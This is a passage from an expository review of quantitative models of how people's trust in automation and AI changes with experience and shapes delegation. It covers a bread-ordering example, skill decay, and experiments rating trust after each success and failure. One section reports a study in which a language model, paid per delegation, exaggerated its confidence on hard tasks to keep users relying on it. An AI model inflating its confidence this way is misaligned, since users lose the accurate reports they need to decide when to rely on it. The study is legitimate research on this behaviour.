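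Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials. In each of the four conditions, they compared how the real and simulated operators were distributed between full manual and full automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance. It also reproduced average trust fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.86. Gao and Lee attributed the lowest largely to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed when the faults began. Each condition had only about six people, so one person could have a large effect on the average.

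These figures measure how well the model fits the data, which is easier than predicting new data. Gao and Lee chose some parameters by searching for values that fitted the same trials, and they say the model needs further tests on other tasks. They also changed one parameter at a time to see how much each mattered. The table gives their results for participants who heard the informative sounds and had manual faults first.

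| Version of the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Gao and Lee's chosen values | 79% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold about 2.6 times as high | 4% |
| Trust does not respond to belief (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust follows belief without inertia (s = 1) | 77% |
| Display conveys capability perfectly (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Display conveys almost nothing (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No noise | 48% |

The threshold matters far more than the inertia of trust. Without the threshold, simulated operators switch back and forth within a trial, whereas real participants spent nearly all of each trial in one mode. Removing the inertia of trust lowers the fit by only two percentage points. The data are therefore good evidence that people stay with their current mode, but little evidence that their trust lags behind their beliefs. Beliefs also lag in the chosen version, and Gao and Lee did not remove both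 lags together, so some inertia may still be necessary.

A threshold is only one possible reason people stayed in one mode. Every trial started under automatic control, and participants would have produced the same pattern if they decided at the start whether to keep it and then didn't reconsider for four minutes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the machine's capability in the middle of a trial and checking whether people respond before the next one begins.

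The noise and threshold values published for the simulations are inconsistent. Gao and Lee give 0.1 as the variance of the noise for this group, but their formula produces their threshold of 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.

The display also affects inertia. Gao and Lee set b₁ to 2 for people who heard informative sounds and 10 for those who heard noise, so simulated operators with the informative sounds noticed changes sooner. A person may therefore be slow to take decisions back from a failing machine because its failures are hard to notice, rather than because the person is especially trusting.

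Gao and Lee also fitted a curve to the simulated operators' behaviour. If x is trust minus self-confidence, the percentage chance of using automatic control is about

100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

This gives 11% when x is −0.5, 61% when x is 0 and 95% when x is 0.5. The percentage changes most when trust and self-confidence are close, so the same fall in trust can affect one person a lot and another hardly at all. The curve fits the simulated operators almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence about real operators. Earlier experiments with people are better evidence, and they found a similar curve.

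### Machines that people can judge only by using them

People can see how some machines perform without relying on them. Gao and Lee give the example of radar in air traffic control, which controllers can watch working even when they don't accept its information. People can judge other machines only by using them. Nobody can tell how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some. The bread manager's software could be either kind. If it displays a forecast every morning, she can compare the forecast with the day's sales even when she placed the order herself. If it calculates a forecast only when she lets it order, she learns nothing about how well it forecasts on the days she orders by hand.

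Whether operators can observe the automation all the time or only while using it matters most after it recovers from a failure. Gao and Lee simulated automation that was better than manual control except during a period of faults. Reliance was the same in both cases until the faults ended. Afterwards, simulated operators returned sooner to the automation they could always observe, because the others had switched to manual control and couldn't see that the automation had improved.

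The worked example shows how distrust can persist in this way. At step 10, the operator takes over with trust at 0.499. Suppose that the machine's capability immediately returns to 0.8. If she can see its performance while working by hand, her trust passes 0.7 after five steps and she switches back. If she can see its performance only while using it, her belief moves towards its initial value. If that value is 0.5, her trust settles at 0.5 and she never returns to the machine, so she never sees how good it has become. In the full model, which includes noise, a large enough chance rise in her preference for the machine can make her try it again.

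The result depends on her first impression. Suppose she initially rated the machine at 0.9 and b₀ is 50, so her belief recovers 2% of the remaining gap at each step. She then switches back after about 50 steps without having learned anything new, even if the machine is still broken. It seems plausible that bad memories fade, but also that people hold on to the last thing they saw. Gao and Lee's data hardly distinguish these possibilities. Setting b₀ to 50, rather than to a very low or very high value, improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three.

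People may also misjudge their own skill because they lack practice. In the juice plant, each trial began under automatic control, so Gao and Lee assumed that participants could always judge the automation but could judge their own manual skill only by taking over. When Gao and Lee gave simulated operators a very low initial belief in their own skill, the model's fit fell from 79% to 29%. An equally low initial belief in the automation reduced the fit only to 75%, because those operators could soon see that they were wrong. Someone who has delegated everything from the start might likewise keep delegating because they have never tested their own skill, even if they don't trust the machine much.

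Gao and Lee suggest that this distinction may explain a conflict between earlier experiments. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automatic pump improved, but participants in two other studies returned to recovered automation without delay. Gao and Lee thought of this explanation after seeing the results, however. A direct test would give two groups the same machine with the same faults, and let only one group see how the machine performs while they work by hand. If that group returned to the machine sooner, missing information would explain at least part of the delay. If both groups returned equally slowly, a lasting change in attitude or a habit of working by hand would be the more likely cause.

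### Choosing between an AI and a human in a few seconds

Gao and Lee extended a theory of single choices to cover long periods of work. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied a related theory to single choices between people and generative AI. They gave 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations in which someone needs guidance, some calling for facts and others for help with personal relationships. For each one, the students moved a slider between an AI system such as ChatGPT and a human, and the software recorded how long they took to respond.

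The researchers used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence within a single choice builds up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, here AI or human. The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions, meaning that evidence built up towards the AI, and 0.70 for social ones, meaning that it built up towards the human.

The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, so the students had almost no leaning before they considered the question. The distance evidence had to travel to a boundary, a measure of caution, was slightly greater for social questions (3.37 against 2.94). According to the model, the students' preferences came mainly from how they judged each question. Like the person who trusts a chatbot with poems but not with references, they had no single level of trust in AI.

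The estimates depend on response times, which are hard to interpret in this task. The model subtracts about 2.4 seconds from every response to account for everything except deciding, such as moving the slider. If a student took longer to read one situation than another, the extra reading time could appear in the estimates as slower accumulation of evidence or greater caution. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also report an average correlation of 0.74 between the estimated rates and the slider positions. This is weaker support for the model than it appears, because the choices the model was built to explain came from the same slider.

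The study cannot show how trust changes with experience, because the students judged each situation once, received no advice and never found out whether the AI or the human would have been right. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that rapid build-up towards AI may help explain why trust in it collapses after errors, but no student saw the AI make an error. The researchers recommend following people over time to see how experience changes the estimates.

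Such a study could distinguish several reasons why people take decisions back from an AI. Suppose students repeated the same choices after an AI had given them wrong answers. If evidence for the AI then built up more slowly, they would be judging it less favourably on each question. If the starting point had moved towards the human, they would be leaning away from the AI before considering the question. If only the boundaries had moved further apart, they would be deciding more cautiously without favouring either side. All three changes could lower the share of choices they gave the AI, but only the first two would mean they viewed it less favourably.

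## Models that treat the share of delegated decisions as a moving quantity

Other models update p directly, whereas in Gao and Lee's model p summarizes all-or-nothing choices. If a person delegates 60% of her decisions today, an equation gives how much her inclination to delegate will rise or fall tomorrow, usually by a small amount. These models differ in whether p settles at a middle level or moves to 0 or 1. The outcome depends less on whether there are two forces or one than on how the size of each step varies with p.

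### Two steps of different sizes

In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed a linear rule for how people and animals learn from repeated outcomes. It is about the simplest rule with two opposing forces. They were modelling laboratory learning, so applying it to AI here is only an illustration:

- after a success, p rises by a(1 − p)
- after a failure, p falls by bp

Each step moves the share a fixed fraction of the way toward 0 or 1. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.3, and the bread manager currently lets the software place half her orders. A good forecast raises that share from 0.5 to 0.55, and a bad one lowers it from 0.5 to 0.35.

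If the software succeeds on a share r of mornings, the drift is

drift = ra(1 − p) − (1 − r)bp

The first term is the push and the second is the pull. They are equal when

p = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

With r = 0.9, the share settles at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75, moving toward that value from either side. If the manager reacted equally strongly to successes and failures (a = b), she would settle at 0.9, the software's success rate.

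On average, the gap between p and its balance point shrinks by 12% each morning, so a manager who starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.46 after five mornings and 0.71 after twenty. But p keeps changing even after it reaches the balance point. At 0.75, one failure lowers it to 0.525, and she then needs seven successes in a row to get back above 0.75. Over a long period, p varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so it can swing widely from week to week even at equilibrium.

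The balance point is usually not the best share to delegate. A manager who can't tell good forecasts from bad does best with p = 1 if the software is better than she is, and p = 0 if it is worse. The linear rule ignores her own ability, so she would settle at 0.75 in both cases, or at 0.9 with equal steps.

With equal steps, the two forces are really one. The rule then becomes

new p = p + a × (outcome − p)

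where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This makes p a running average of the software's record, with recent mornings counting for more, and Gao and Lee's equation for trust has the same form. A person who follows this rule has a single opinion that she updates. Unequal steps can't be written this way, because the size of the step depends on whether the software succeeded. Even so, the average drift in the example equals 0.12 × (0.75 − p), which looks like one force drawing her towards 0.75.

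The calculation assumes that every morning the manager sees how the software would have done. If she sees this only on mornings when she delegates, the drift is multiplied by p. The balance point stays at 0.75, but a manager who delegates little learns slowly, and one who has stopped delegating never starts again.

### A comparison with only one force at a time

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, model someone who compares the AI's performance with their own. If h is the person's skill and A is the AI's, both from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, then delegation changes at the rate

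dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − h)² − (1 − A)²]

The squared terms are the losses from doing the task alone and from delegating it, so a skill of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16 and a skill of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04. The constant k sets how quickly people adapt. The factor p(1 − p) makes change fastest at p = 0.5 and stops it at p = 0 and p = 1.

The sign of the bracket depends only on whether the AI or the person is more skilled. At every level, p rises if the AI is better and falls if the person is, so only one force acts at a time. With fixed skills, p approaches 1 or 0. For a person with skill 0.6, an AI with skill 0.8 and k = 3, p takes about 7.7 units of time to go from 0.2 to 0.8 and another 8.9 to reach 0.99.

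This is where a person who can't tell good cases from bad should end up, but only because Huang and Vishnoi assume she can estimate both losses correctly. Their main equation has no separate term for trust or distrust. Trust could enter through one of their variants, in which the person responds to how skilled she believes the AI is. If she overrates the AI, she may keep delegating decisions she would make better herself.

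In another variant, people can take decisions back without distrusting the AI. A teacher sometimes detects AI-written work and marks it more harshly, which raises the loss for an AI with skill 0.8 from 0.04 to 0.2 on detected work. If the teacher detects half of such work, the average loss is 0.12. A student with skill 0.7, whose own loss is 0.09, would delegate less and less at that detection rate, but more and more if the teacher detected nothing.

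It is tempting to conclude that two forces lead to a middle level and one force leads to an extreme. But the result depends on the step sizes. In the linear rule, a person at p = 0.9 has little room to rise and a long way to fall, so a success adds 0.01 and a failure takes away 0.27. The factor p(1 − p) instead shrinks upward and downward steps equally. Suppose that the manager's steps were ap(1 − p) after a success and bp(1 − p) after a failure. She would still respond to both kinds of outcome, but the drift would be

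drift = p(1 − p)[ra − (1 − r)b]

With the same software record and the same two constants as before, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06 whatever p is, so the share of delegated decisions rises to 1 instead of settling at 0.75.

To tell these rules apart, researchers would need to compare how much people who delegate a lot and people who delegate little change after the same outcome. A group average would not help because it can hide a split between heavy and light users, as it can with the weight of advice. Some workplace records show such a split among managers.

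### Skill that depends on practice

The person's skill doesn't stay fixed in Huang and Vishnoi's full model. It grows when she does the task and decays when she delegates it:

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[(1 − p)(1 − h) − cph]

The first term in the bracket is learning from practice, which is faster when she has more left to learn. The second is forgetting, and c sets its strength. If an employer fixed p, skill would settle at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + cp). With c = 2, this is 0.67 for someone who delegates a fifth of her tasks and 0.33 for someone who delegates half. Lowering p again would restore the skill.

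When people also choose p, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person does everything herself and becomes perfectly skilled (h = 1, p = 0). In the other, she delegates everything and loses her skill (h = 0, p = 1). Between them is an unstable balance point, where her skill equals the AI's and almost any small departure grows.

The table shows results for two people, calculated with Huang and Vishnoi's default values (A = 0.5, k = 3, c = 2) in steps of one unit of time. Both start with a skill of 0.4, slightly below the AI's. One starts by delegating 15% of tasks and the other 35%.

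| Step | Skill, starting at p = 0.15 | Share delegated | Skill, starting at p = 0.35 | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

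Both people delegate more at first because the AI is better than they are. The first person still practises enough to become better than the AI by step 2, and then starts delegating less. The second improves a little, but soon loses more skill through forgetting than she gains through practice. As her skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so she delegates still more.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single rising curve separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to full dependence. A person who starts with more skill can delegate more at first and still reach the high-skill outcome. With the model's default values, a beginner with a skill of 0.2 ends up fully dependent if she initially delegates more than about 7% of her tasks.

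A better AI lowers the curve, which enlarges the low-skill region. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the first person in the table no longer escapes that region. Her skill peaks at about 0.52, and she delegates more at every step. A better AI is harder to overtake, and because its advantage is larger, she also hands over tasks sooner and has less time to practice.

Delegation can still help for a while. Huang and Vishnoi compare each person with someone of the same initial skill who has no AI, and prove that the person with the AI always performs worse after some point, which comes no later than when the person without AI catches up with the AI's skill. In their equations, someone who starts at 0.2 without AI takes 2.1 units of time to catch up with an AI with skill 0.5, 6.5 for one at 0.8 and 23 for one at 0.95. A study that ended before then might find only benefits.

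The long-run loss depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does. If the manager could never forecast demand better than the software, however long she practised, delegating every order would weaken her skill but would not make the orders less accurate. The same equation would then describe a sensible division of labour, except on days when the software was unavailable.

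The two outcomes persist under several changes to the model, so they don't depend on one exact equation. When Huang and Vishnoi added random noise to the way people adjust delegation, simulated people still split into the same two groups, although chance decided the outcome near the boundary. When simulated people could also learn by studying the AI's output, those who delegated everything kept some skill, but less than the AI's. These checks aren't evidence that real people behave this way, and Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to observed behaviour.

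They do explain how researchers could test it. A researcher would record which tasks people delegate, occasionally give them tasks to do alone, and estimate the boundary from the results. People who start on opposite sides of it should then diverge. In an invented five-session example in the first version of the paper, the share delegated falls from 0.45 to 0.40 before the last session, although the AI's work is still much better than the learner's. Without noise, the model doesn't allow such a fall, so the example shows how easily data could depart from the equation.

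### When losses count for more than gains

Many people probably react more strongly to an AI's failures than to its successes. In the first version of their paper, Huang and Vishnoi modeled this with a factor that multiplies every downward change in p. A factor of 2 makes delegation fall twice as fast when the person is better than the AI, but does not change how fast it rises when the AI is better. In the latest version, they present the factor instead as an intervention that could protect people's skills.

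This factor changes how fast p moves but not its direction, because the equation compares average losses before applying the factor. With fixed skills, the person therefore reaches the same extreme sooner. When skill can change, a larger factor shrinks the low-skill region, but only for people who start out better than the AI. Someone below the AI's level who is on course to overtake it isn't reducing delegation yet, so the factor has no downward change to multiply.

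People usually see individual results, however, and an AI's results vary. Suppose the software does better than the manager on 70% of mornings, and each of these changes her inclination to delegate by +0.2. On the other 30% it does worse, and each of these changes it by −0.3. To keep the p(1 − p) form, multiply each figure by that factor. The average of the figures is

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.05

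so p runs to 1. If she counts losses double, the average becomes

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04

and p runs to 0. Any factor above about 1.56 reverses the direction. She ends up never using software that is better than she is on average, because she reacts to each morning separately instead of comparing average performance.

The same doubling has a much smaller effect under the linear rule, where raising b from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the balance point from 0.75 to 0.60. Experiments that measure trust after each success and failure can estimate the size of the asymmetry, but its long-run effect also depends on which rule people follow.

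Huang and Vishnoi represent an AI whose quality varies from task to task as a steady AI with the same average loss. For example, an AI with skill 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.3 on the others has an average loss of 0.25, the same as a steady AI with skill 0.5. This substitution works when people give gains and losses equal weight. If they don't, two AIs with the same average loss can lead to opposite outcomes, and people are more likely to abandon the more erratic one.

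### A claimed threshold for whole societies

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations for a whole population. Skill again grows with practice and decays with delegation. In the notation used above, delegation follows

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[g(A − h) + sp]

The first term in the bracket is the gap between the AI's skill and the person's, and g sets how strongly that gap affects p. The second is social pressure, which grows as more people delegate and can only raise p. People may therefore keep delegating more to an AI that is less skilled than they are. In this kind of model, social pressure raises delegation for a reason other than trust, just as the teacher who detects AI work lowers it for a reason other than distrust.

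Park and colleagues claim that human skill falls abruptly once the AI's skill passes about 0.85. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, 50 times at each level of AI skill. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's skill was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 for an AI at 0.85, 0.16 for one at 0.90 and 0.05 for one at 0.95. The threshold is the level of AI skill at which average human skill drops most steeply.

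The curve shows what happened to a population that started with an average skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 0.1, not a general limit on AI skill. In Park and colleagues' equations, the state in which people have full skill and delegate nothing is stable for every AI with skill below 1. They also describe a population that starts at a skill of 0.95 and a delegation level of 0.02 and stays near full skill for all such AIs. A collapse near 0.85 is much less surprising when the simulated people start at an average of 0.8, because an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them.

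Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations that carry people over the boundary into dependence. Under their printed equation, however, chance isn't always needed. With g and s both set to 0.5, delegation rises whenever A − h + p is positive. If the AI (A) is at 0.90 and delegation (p) starts at 0.1, this sum can't fall below zero even for a person with perfect skill (h = 1). The simulations also use a setting called scope, the share of tasks the AI can do, which doesn't appear in the printed equations, so readers can't work out the threshold from the equations alone.

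The paper compares real systems with the threshold by dividing their benchmark scores by those of human experts. These ratios aren't on the same scale as A, because they measure exam performance relative to experts, while A belongs to a simulation whose threshold changes with the population's starting skill. GPT-4's ratio of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that it has crossed the threshold, even though the number is slightly higher. Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

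They also report that the model, with three fitted numbers, accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. However, they used each country's level of internet adoption in place of delegation, so the fit tests only the equation for skill, not whether people delegate more when a machine outperforms them. Internet use is also a poor proxy for handing over mathematics problems, and because the scores end in 2022, they provide almost no evidence about chatbots.

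The fit may also be less impressive than it sounds. The model describes how scores change, so it needs a starting score for each of the fifteen countries, which its three shared numbers can't supply. If the starting scores came from the data, much of the 94.6% could reflect lasting differences between countries. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it has a lower BIC, a measure that penalises each fitted number. Its BIC is 521, compared with 547 for an exponential curve and 541 for a separate straight line for each country. Counting the fifteen starting scores as fitted numbers would add about 69 to their model's BIC, making it higher than the other two.

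Park and colleagues simulate AI failures as outages that force everyone to work without the AI for one step, so a failure affects skill by giving people practice, whereas in the linear rule it lowers p by disappointing the user. With an AI at 0.90, outages on a quarter of steps raised final skill from 0.127 to 0.346. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised it from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe the second result as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.305 is less than half of the skill the population started with.

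### Advisers that respond to trust

All these models treat the AI as passive, in that its skill may vary by chance but doesn't depend on how much people trust it. This assumption is reasonable for a forecasting program with fixed code, but less so for an AI whose training rewards it for being used, or for a company that decides how much to spend on safety.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an adviser that earns a fee each time a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the adviser knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user can then delegate the task for the fee or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, the fee is 2, and she would pay 5 to avoid the effort of doing the task herself. Doing it herself leaves her with a net gain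 of 5, so she should delegate only if the adviser's chance of success is above 70%, since 10 × 0.7 − 2 = 5.

She doesn't know whether the adviser is honest or how capable it is. She updates her beliefs about both after each round, but she sees how well the adviser performed only in rounds when she delegated. An honest adviser always reports its true confidence, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds.

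In the last round, the user's choice depends on the odds that a report of high confidence comes from an easy task rather than a bluff. She delegates after such a report if the odds are good enough, and otherwise she never delegates, which Arghal and colleagues call the distrust region. In another region, blind trust, she can end up delegating regardless of what the adviser reports. The border between distrust and ordinary trust is the point where a single comparison changes sign.

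Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic adviser can't be expected to report honestly. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a confident report. The adviser would then bluff on hard tasks, because it could do so without losing her trust.

An adviser that values future fees enough limits its bluffing when one failure could drive the user away. But the more she trusts its honesty and ability, the more readily she excuses a failure, and the more it bluffs. Once its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it reports high confidence on every hard task. It may also understate its confidence, but only if she thinks most advisers are dishonest.

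Arghal and colleagues tested whether an AI would do this by giving a language model the adviser's role and telling it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being right. It was already overconfident when simply asked for its confidence, averaging 82% against an accuracy of 73%. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy, and halved the difference in confidence between the model's right and wrong answers.

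They calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest adviser. She would still lose 71% of that amount even if she knew exactly how often the adviser bluffed, because the reports no longer contain enough information to separate easy tasks from hard ones. The results are evidence that a language model will exaggerate when it benefits from being used. They don't show how real people's trust responds, because the user is simulated and updates her beliefs perfectly.

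Delegation can settle at a different level if the adviser's success rate depends on how much people rely on it. Suppose the manager follows the linear rule with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, but the software's success rate drops as she relies on it more, from 0.9 when p is 0 to 0.6 when p is 1. The balance point falls from 0.75 to 0.5, where the software succeeds on 75% of mornings. Someone who looked only at her delegation level might think she had become more distrustful, even though she reacts to failures exactly as before.

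The effect on Huang and Vishnoi's equation is larger. Suppose the person's skill stays at 0.6 while the AI's effective skill falls steadily from 0.8 when p is 0 to 0.4 when p is 1. Delegation rises when p is below 0.5, because the AI is better there, and falls when p is above 0.5, because the person is better. It therefore settles at 0.5 instead of running to an extreme, even though the equation still makes only one comparison, between the AI's skill and the person's. A stable middle level therefore doesn't prove that trust and distrust are opposing each other.

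*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers instead of advisers and defines trust as checking less often. Developers produce either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Some users always use the AI and some never do. Others check every round, at a cost, and stop using the AI when they find it is unsafe.

Two further kinds of user begin by checking the AI every round. One follows a rule for trust. After a set number of safe rounds in a row, she keeps using the AI and checks only occasionally, until she catches it being unsafe. The other follows a rule for distrust. After a set number of unsafe rounds in a row, she stops using the AI and checks only occasionally, until she finds that it has become safe. Each rule has its own threshold and rate of checking, so trust can form faster or slower than distrust.

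In this model, trust saves effort but doesn't raise the delegation level, because a user who checks every round already uses a safe AI every time. Suppose there are ten rounds, and a user starts to trust the AI after three safe ones and then checks 10% of the time. She makes 3.7 checks on average instead of ten, but if the AI became unsafe, she would need ten rounds on average to notice. Similarly, a user who distrusts an AI and rarely checks it after abandoning it is slow to find out that it has improved. Both attitudes delay delegation's response to changes in the AI's quality, rather than raising or lowering delegation themselves.

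Developers respond to whether users check their AI. Suppose that having users is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 1 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.5. If everyone uses the AI without checking, a safe developer earns 3 per round and an unsafe one 3.5. If everyone checks, the unsafe developer loses its users after the first of ten rounds and averages 0.35, while the safe one still earns 3. But as long as developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who do, because they avoid the cost of checking. If people copy whoever is doing best, checking can therefore die out even while it is keeping developers safe.

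Bashir and colleagues find three long-run patterns when users and developers both adapt: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The third requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checking easy enough that users still do it occasionally. Delegation is high in the second and third patterns, so one couldn't tell from p alone whether users' trust is justified or they have stopped checking an unsafe system.

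## Experiments that measure trust after each success and failure

Predicting delegation from experience requires knowing how much each success raises trust and each failure lowers it. Researchers measure this by having people use a machine dozens of times and rate their trust after every result. Ratings fall more after a failure than they rise after a success, but much of that difference would appear even if people gave successes and failures equal weight. When people instead report how accurate they expect an AI to be, most of their reports don't change after a result.

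### Forty memory tests with a fallible adviser

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested 75 adults with an average age of 23. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they thought they had seen before. A program then recommended one of the two, and they picked again. They learned whether their final answer was correct and, because there were only two pictures, could tell whether the program had been right. At the end of each trial, they rated their trust in the program on a slider, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100.

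The program was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it made mistakes but not how many. Their first answer shows how they would have done alone, and the change from one trust rating to the next shows how they responded to the result.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
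| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |

The two remaining combinations hardly ever occurred, because participants almost never rejected a picture that both they and the program had chosen.

Trust rose after every kind of success and fell after every kind of failure, and the falls were larger. When participants were wrong both times, a program failure lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6. When they were right both times, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) for the difference between the fall and the rise were 0.66 and 0.62 respectively, which psychologists usually call medium. The program failed on up to 12 of the 40 trials, whereas in earlier experiments the machine had failed only once or twice, so surprise at a rare event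 might have explained the large falls in trust there.

Trust also depended on whether the participant's own first answer had been right. A correct recommendation that led to a correct final answer raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant had first been wrong and 1.2 if they had first been right (d = 0.53). The evidence is weaker for failures, where a wrong recommendation that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right and 4.2 if they had first been wrong (d = 0.24, p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues conclude that people's trust in a machine is probably tied to their confidence in themselves, whereas Gao and Lee's model updates the two separately.

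People may learn more about an adviser from a disagreement than from an agreement, whoever turns out to be right, and this would explain the results equally well. With only two pictures to choose from, when the program is right, participants who are wrong must have disagreed with it and those who are right must have agreed. With three or more pictures, the participant and the program could both be wrong and still disagree, which would separate the two explanations, at least for failures.

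The consequences of an error also mattered. When participants had initially been right, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed a wrong recommendation and 3.7 if they ignored it (d = 0.36), even though the program had made the same mistake in both cases. By the same logic, the bread manager would lose more trust after a bad forecast that filled her bins than after one she had overruled. If so, people who delegate more would lose more trust per failure, because they act on more of the machine's errors.

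Asking participants to rate their trust forty times may also change how much they trust the system or how they report it. They might watch for errors more closely than they otherwise would, move the slider after each result because the question seems to call for it, or get bored and leave it where it was. Yang and colleagues had no comparison group that did the task without rating trust, so nobody can tell from their data how large these effects are.

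A single question may also miss part of what people mean by trust. When the program was right 80% of the time, the last slider rating averaged 73.8, but the twelve-statement questionnaire by Jian and colleagues that participants then completed averaged 54.1. The final slider ratings followed the program's accuracy fairly closely, averaging 56.6 at 70% accuracy, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%, so some participants may have used the slider to estimate accuracy.

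### Further to fall

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it simply because trust has further to fall. For example, if trust is 0.75 and the linear rule with equal steps moves it 5% of the distance to 1 after a success or to 0 after a failure, a success adds 0.0125 and a failure subtracts 0.0375, three times as much. The rule weights both outcomes equally, yet it produces about the same imbalance as the experiment, where the falls in the two matched comparisons were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises.

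Yang and colleagues therefore show that failures have larger effects on trust, but their averages don't show that people give failures more weight. Under the equal-weight explanation, trust follows a running average, so a failure should lower trust in a reliable program more than in an unreliable one, because people trust the reliable one more to begin with. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in this drop between the three levels of accuracy. This counts slightly against that explanation, although the groups were probably too small to reveal a modest difference.

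In some of the models described earlier, giving failures more weight than successes can lead people to stop delegating to a machine that outperforms them. High trust also has more room to fall than to rise, but that alone can't cause this, because under the linear rule with equal weights on successes and failures, trust settles at the machine's success rate.

### Trust as a tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model that separates these two sources of imbalance. It keeps two running totals, A for good experience and B for bad, and trust is the good share of the whole:

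trust = A / (A + B)

Each success adds a fixed amount to A, and each failure adds a fixed amount to B. The starting values of A and B represent what the person expects before using the machine. The model also gives a range of likely ratings around this average, using a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The range narrows as A and B grow.

Suppose the bread manager starts with A = 8 and B = 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Each success adds 1 to A, and each failure adds 3 to B. One failure raises B to 5 and lowers her trust to 8/13, or about 0.62. She then needs twelve successes to bring her trust back to 20/25, or 0.80.

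The number of successes that make up for one failure is

(failure weight / success weight) × (A / B)

She therefore needs 3 × 4 = 12 successes to make up for one failure. With equal weights she would still need four, because A is four times B. The factor of 4 comes from her high trust, and only the factor of 3 comes from asymmetric updating. At low trust, a success can change her trust more than a failure does. If she started with A = 2 and B = 8, a success would raise her trust from 0.20 to 0.27, while a failure would lower it only to 0.15, despite the triple weight on failures.

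If the software succeeds on 90% of mornings, her trust eventually settles at 0.75 under both the tally model and the linear rule with the same three-to-one weighting. In the tally model, however, each success or failure changes her trust less as experience builds up. With A = 80 and B = 20, a failure lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.78.

Trust therefore changes more slowly as experience accumulates. After ten failures in a row, trust falls to 0.20 for the newcomer with totals of 8 and 2, but only to 0.62 for the veteran with 80 and 20. The veteran's slower change makes sense if the software's quality never changes, as Guo and Yang assume, but if an update has just broken the software, she will be slow to notice.

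### Predicting one person's trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. An automatic detector, right 70% to 90% of the time, warned them of threats. Each person did 100 trials and rated their trust in the detector after each one. To predict one person's ratings, the model learned typical starting totals and weights from the other 38 people. It then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

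The average prediction error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had restricted both to the detector's record, so the comparison may understate how accurate they can be. A simpler baseline would have been to predict that trust stays at the last known rating. This might work well, because most people's trust settled as the session went on.

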